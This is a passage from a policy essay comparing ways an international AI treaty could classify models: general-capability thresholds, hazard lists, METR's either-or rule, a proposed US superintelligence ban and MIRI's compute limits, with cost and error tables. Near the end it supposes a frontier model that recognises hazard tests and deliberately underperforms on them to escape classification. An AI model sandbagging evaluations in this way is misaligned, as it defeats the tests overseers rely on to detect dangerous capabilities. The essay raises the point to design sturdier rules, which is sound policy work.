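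A gate saves money because most models never need a hazard test. But it also lets a company avoid every hazard test at once by getting a falsely low general score or keeping its training just under the limit.

### METR's either-or rule

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. A developer that adopts it can rely on cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

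- The model is below a general capability threshold, set a little under the best models of early 2024.
- It is below a "pre-hazard threshold" on cheap tests for weapons, cyberattack and AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must run full hazard tests and adopt whatever safeguards the results require. METR leaves the scores blank for each developer to fill in.

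A model crosses the general threshold if it reaches the chosen figure on any one benchmark, including those for exam questions, mathematics and programming. If the treaty used an average instead, a model that excelled at programming could stay below the threshold because its general knowledge was poor.

The pre-hazard thresholds are low on purpose. One of the biology tests consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% on it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. METR recommends a threshold significantly below both. If a developer chose 45%, a model that scored 50% would need full tests, although it would be far from expert level. Many of these models would be harmless, but that is tolerable because crossing the threshold leads only to more testing. The most expensive duties, such as security against theft by governments, depend on a second, higher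 set of hazard thresholds.

The template also uses general capability to save work. A developer can sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it is generally weaker than a model that testers have already cleared. The EU's code has a similar shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This is reasonable for two ordinary models from the same company, but it could wrongly clear a specialist model, whose general score is a poor guide to its ability in its speciality.

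A treaty would have to update METR's figures. Most current models from the leading developers are far above the level of early 2024, so nearly all of them would now need full tests under the general threshold. The testing schedule may also be too slow. After the first full assessment, the template requires another at least every six months, and sooner for a model trained with four times as much effective computation. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about seven points in six months, and a gap of five points has separated failure from success on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test.

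### A ceiling on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules.

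The ban also lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" below this ceiling. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

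In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models can already hack into computers in this way and automate AI research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. If so, the ceiling would add almost nothing, because a model would break the rule on precursors long before it was superintelligent. The sponsors may want the ban to apply that early, since one that began only at superintelligence could come too late. But the ban on precursors would remain in force even after the department had set its rules and the pause had ended.

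A developer might be able to bring a banned model back into use by removing the forbidden capability. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued before the bill, Sanders and Casar wanted the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal might work for knowledge of biological weapons, but it would be much harder for AI research, because a model does most of that work with the same programming skills that customers pay for.

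The wording of the ceiling also changed. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, but the bill, as Stan describes it, covers only those that exceed it. The bill would therefore allow a system exactly as good as people in every field, which the summary would have made illegal. Neither version names a test for deciding whether a model is over the limit.

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against AI that builds better AI, which would amount to a hazard list with a single entry.

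### MIRI's ceiling on compute

MIRI's draft agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit training compute but does not list dangerous abilities. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

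They expect a halt to reduce other dangers too, such as the misuse of powerful AI. It would do less about existing models, which people could keep using and could train further with up to 10²³ operations. That is more than 7,000 times the computation O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach their filtered models dangerous biology. A developer could therefore turn an existing model into a cyberattack specialist without breaking the compute limit, though using new methods to do so might break the ban on research.

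A related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely complete a test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The amount of computation then serves as evidence of purpose, as the quantity of a chemical does in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

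The draft also closes a loophole in counting operations. Developers can train with less precise numbers, so that each operation takes less computing power. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers converts to roughly 0.75 × 10²⁴ of the usual 16-bit operations, which would be under a limit of 10²⁴. But the draft counts the higher of the two figures, so this run would be over the limit.

### Four models under five rules

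Suppose a treaty's list has an entry for cyberattack and an entry for biological weapons that covers help to specialists as well as novices. Its general threshold is an ECI of 160. If it has a ceiling, that is 165. Inspectors have to classify four models:

- A frontier generalist scores 166 and meets both entries.
- A small genome model helps specialists to design dangerous viruses, so it meets the biology entry. It can't take most of the tests in the index and has no general score.
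- A frontier model whose developer removed dangerous biology from the training data scores 161. It meets neither entry.
- A mid-range model scores 150, but its developer trained it intensively to break into computers, and it meets the cyber entry.

The table assumes that every test gives the right answer.

| Model | General scale only | List only | Gate | Either-or rule | List with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
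| Frontier generalist | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Banned |
| Small genome model | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Frontier model without dangerous biology | Caught | Not covered | Tested, then cleared | Caught | Not covered |
| Mid-range cyber specialist | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The gate misses both specialists, just as the general scale does. Its only advantage over the scale is that it tests the frontier model without dangerous biology and then clears it. The either-or rule catches all four models. The ceiling changes the result only for the generalist, which the treaty would ban even if its safeguards were excellent.

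Whether a treaty should cover the frontier model without dangerous biological abilities depends on what else the model can do. If it has a dangerous ability that nobody has listed, the list misses that ability, with or without a ceiling. The gate misses it too if inspectors test only for listed hazards, but a duty to search for other hazards, like the one in the EU's code, might reveal it. Under the either-or rule, the developer would at least have to protect the model against theft and report accidents.

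The list does well in this table partly because the tests are perfect. If the generalist recognised the hazard tests and deliberately scored low on them, a list alone would miss it, even though it is the most capable of the four models. The gate would select it for testing and then clear it. Only the general scale, the either-or rule and the ceiling would still catch it, and they would miss it too if it also deliberately scored low on ordinary tests.

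### Would two yardsticks cost twice as much?

A treaty that uses both yardsticks has to run two tests, but this can take less work than lowering the threshold on one test until it covers everything. In the earlier example of 300 imaginary models, a general threshold had to be as low as 73 to catch all 37 that were dangerous in biology, and that required 81 inspections.

An either-or rule would do better. If inspectors visited every model that scored above 90 in either general capability or biology, they would make 47 inspections and find every dangerous model. Ten of the inspected models would be harmless, compared with 44 under the general threshold.

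To apply this rule, someone has to give all 300 models a biology test. Suppose that a set of questions costs $20,000 per model and a full inspection costs $2 million:

| Rule | Biology questions | Full inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General score above 73 | None | $162 million | $162 million |
| Either score above 90 | $6 million | $94 million | $100 million |
| Full inspection of every model | None | $600 million | $600 million |

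These prices are invented, but the either-or rule would still be cheaper than the general threshold unless the questions cost more than about $227,000 per model. A treaty covering ten hazards would need ten sets of questions, and each set would reduce the saving.

Real tests also make mistakes, and the two ways of combining them make different ones. Suppose a general test and a hazard test each catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated:

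| A model must … | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| cross both thresholds (gate) | 81% | 1% |
| cross either threshold (either-or rule) | 99% | 19% |

An either-or rule is therefore a good way to decide which models need a closer look, because a false alarm only leads to another test, but it is a poor way to decide which models to ban. A rule that lists six traits can misclassify a harmless system in six ways. The American bill attaches its heaviest penalties, up to 20 years in prison, to rules that a system can break by having any one of several traits.

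The errors may also be related. A model that deliberately fails a hazard test may deliberately fail a general one too, in which case the either-or rule would catch fewer than 99%.

### Would two yardsticks cause more disputes?

Negotiators would have to agree on a general threshold, every entry in the hazard list, and a rule for cases in which the two give different results. If a model scored 166, above the general threshold, but passed every hazard test, its developer would cite the test results while a rival government would cite the score.

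The treaty could avoid much of this conflict by basing different duties on each measure. The general score could determine whether a developer has to declare a model and admit inspectors, while hazard tests determine which safeguards the model needs. The developer of the model that scored 166 would have to admit inspectors but would not need safeguards against biological weapons. A dispute over the biology results would not delay inspections, because the right to inspect would depend only on the general score.

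Using both a general scale and a hazard list could also make deadlock less harmful. If one government blocked a new hazard entry for an ability it wanted to keep, inspectors could still examine the most capable models with that ability under the general threshold. If governments kept raising the general threshold for commercial reasons, as the United States did with computers, the entry for biological weapons would not change. Negotiators could also sign whichever part they finished first.

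But a list can weaken the general part of a treaty. A state could argue, much as some have about the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, that the list contains every danger the parties cared about, and that a high general score alone justifies at most a brief visit. The treaty would have to state that the general duties apply even when a model matches no entry on the list.

### Can narrow models get past the first filter?

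The genome model shows that this objection rules out a simple gate. The EU's power to designate models below 10²⁵ operations doesn't help, because it applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines normally require a general-purpose model to generate language, images or video, and a genome model generates genetic sequences.

METR's condition on training data could also require full tests for narrow biological models. The genome model would need them because of its training data, whatever its general score. To avoid burdening every university laboratory, a treaty could apply this condition only to models trained with more than a low limit of computation, as President Biden's revoked order did. The full tests would also have to suit the model. METR warns that biological design tools may need evaluations and safeguards beyond those in its template.

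MIRI's limits would cover some genome models by accident. The 10-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier took 1.2 × 10²³ operations to train, which is between MIRI's two thresholds, so its developer would need approval and monitoring. But a developer of a smaller model could stay below the lower threshold of 10²² operations.

Training data would be less useful for spotting the cyber specialist, because a model learns much of what it needs for cyberattack from ordinary programming. The treaty would need a cheap cyber test, like those in METR's template, which a company that has to declare its models could easily run. A criminal group that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further will not declare it, whatever rule the treaty uses to classify finished models.

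Inspectors could act before the original developer releases the model. The summary by Sanders and Casar extends their ceiling to any system that people can "easily" modify to exceed it, and a treaty could extend its hazard entries the same way. METR already asks testers to consider what a malicious person with the full model could achieve, including by training it to attempt harmful tasks. Negotiators would have to replace "easily" with a limit on computation, such as 1% of the amount used for the original training. If inspectors could make the mid-range model meet the cyber entry within that limit, the treaty would classify it under that entry, and its developer could not release the parameters.
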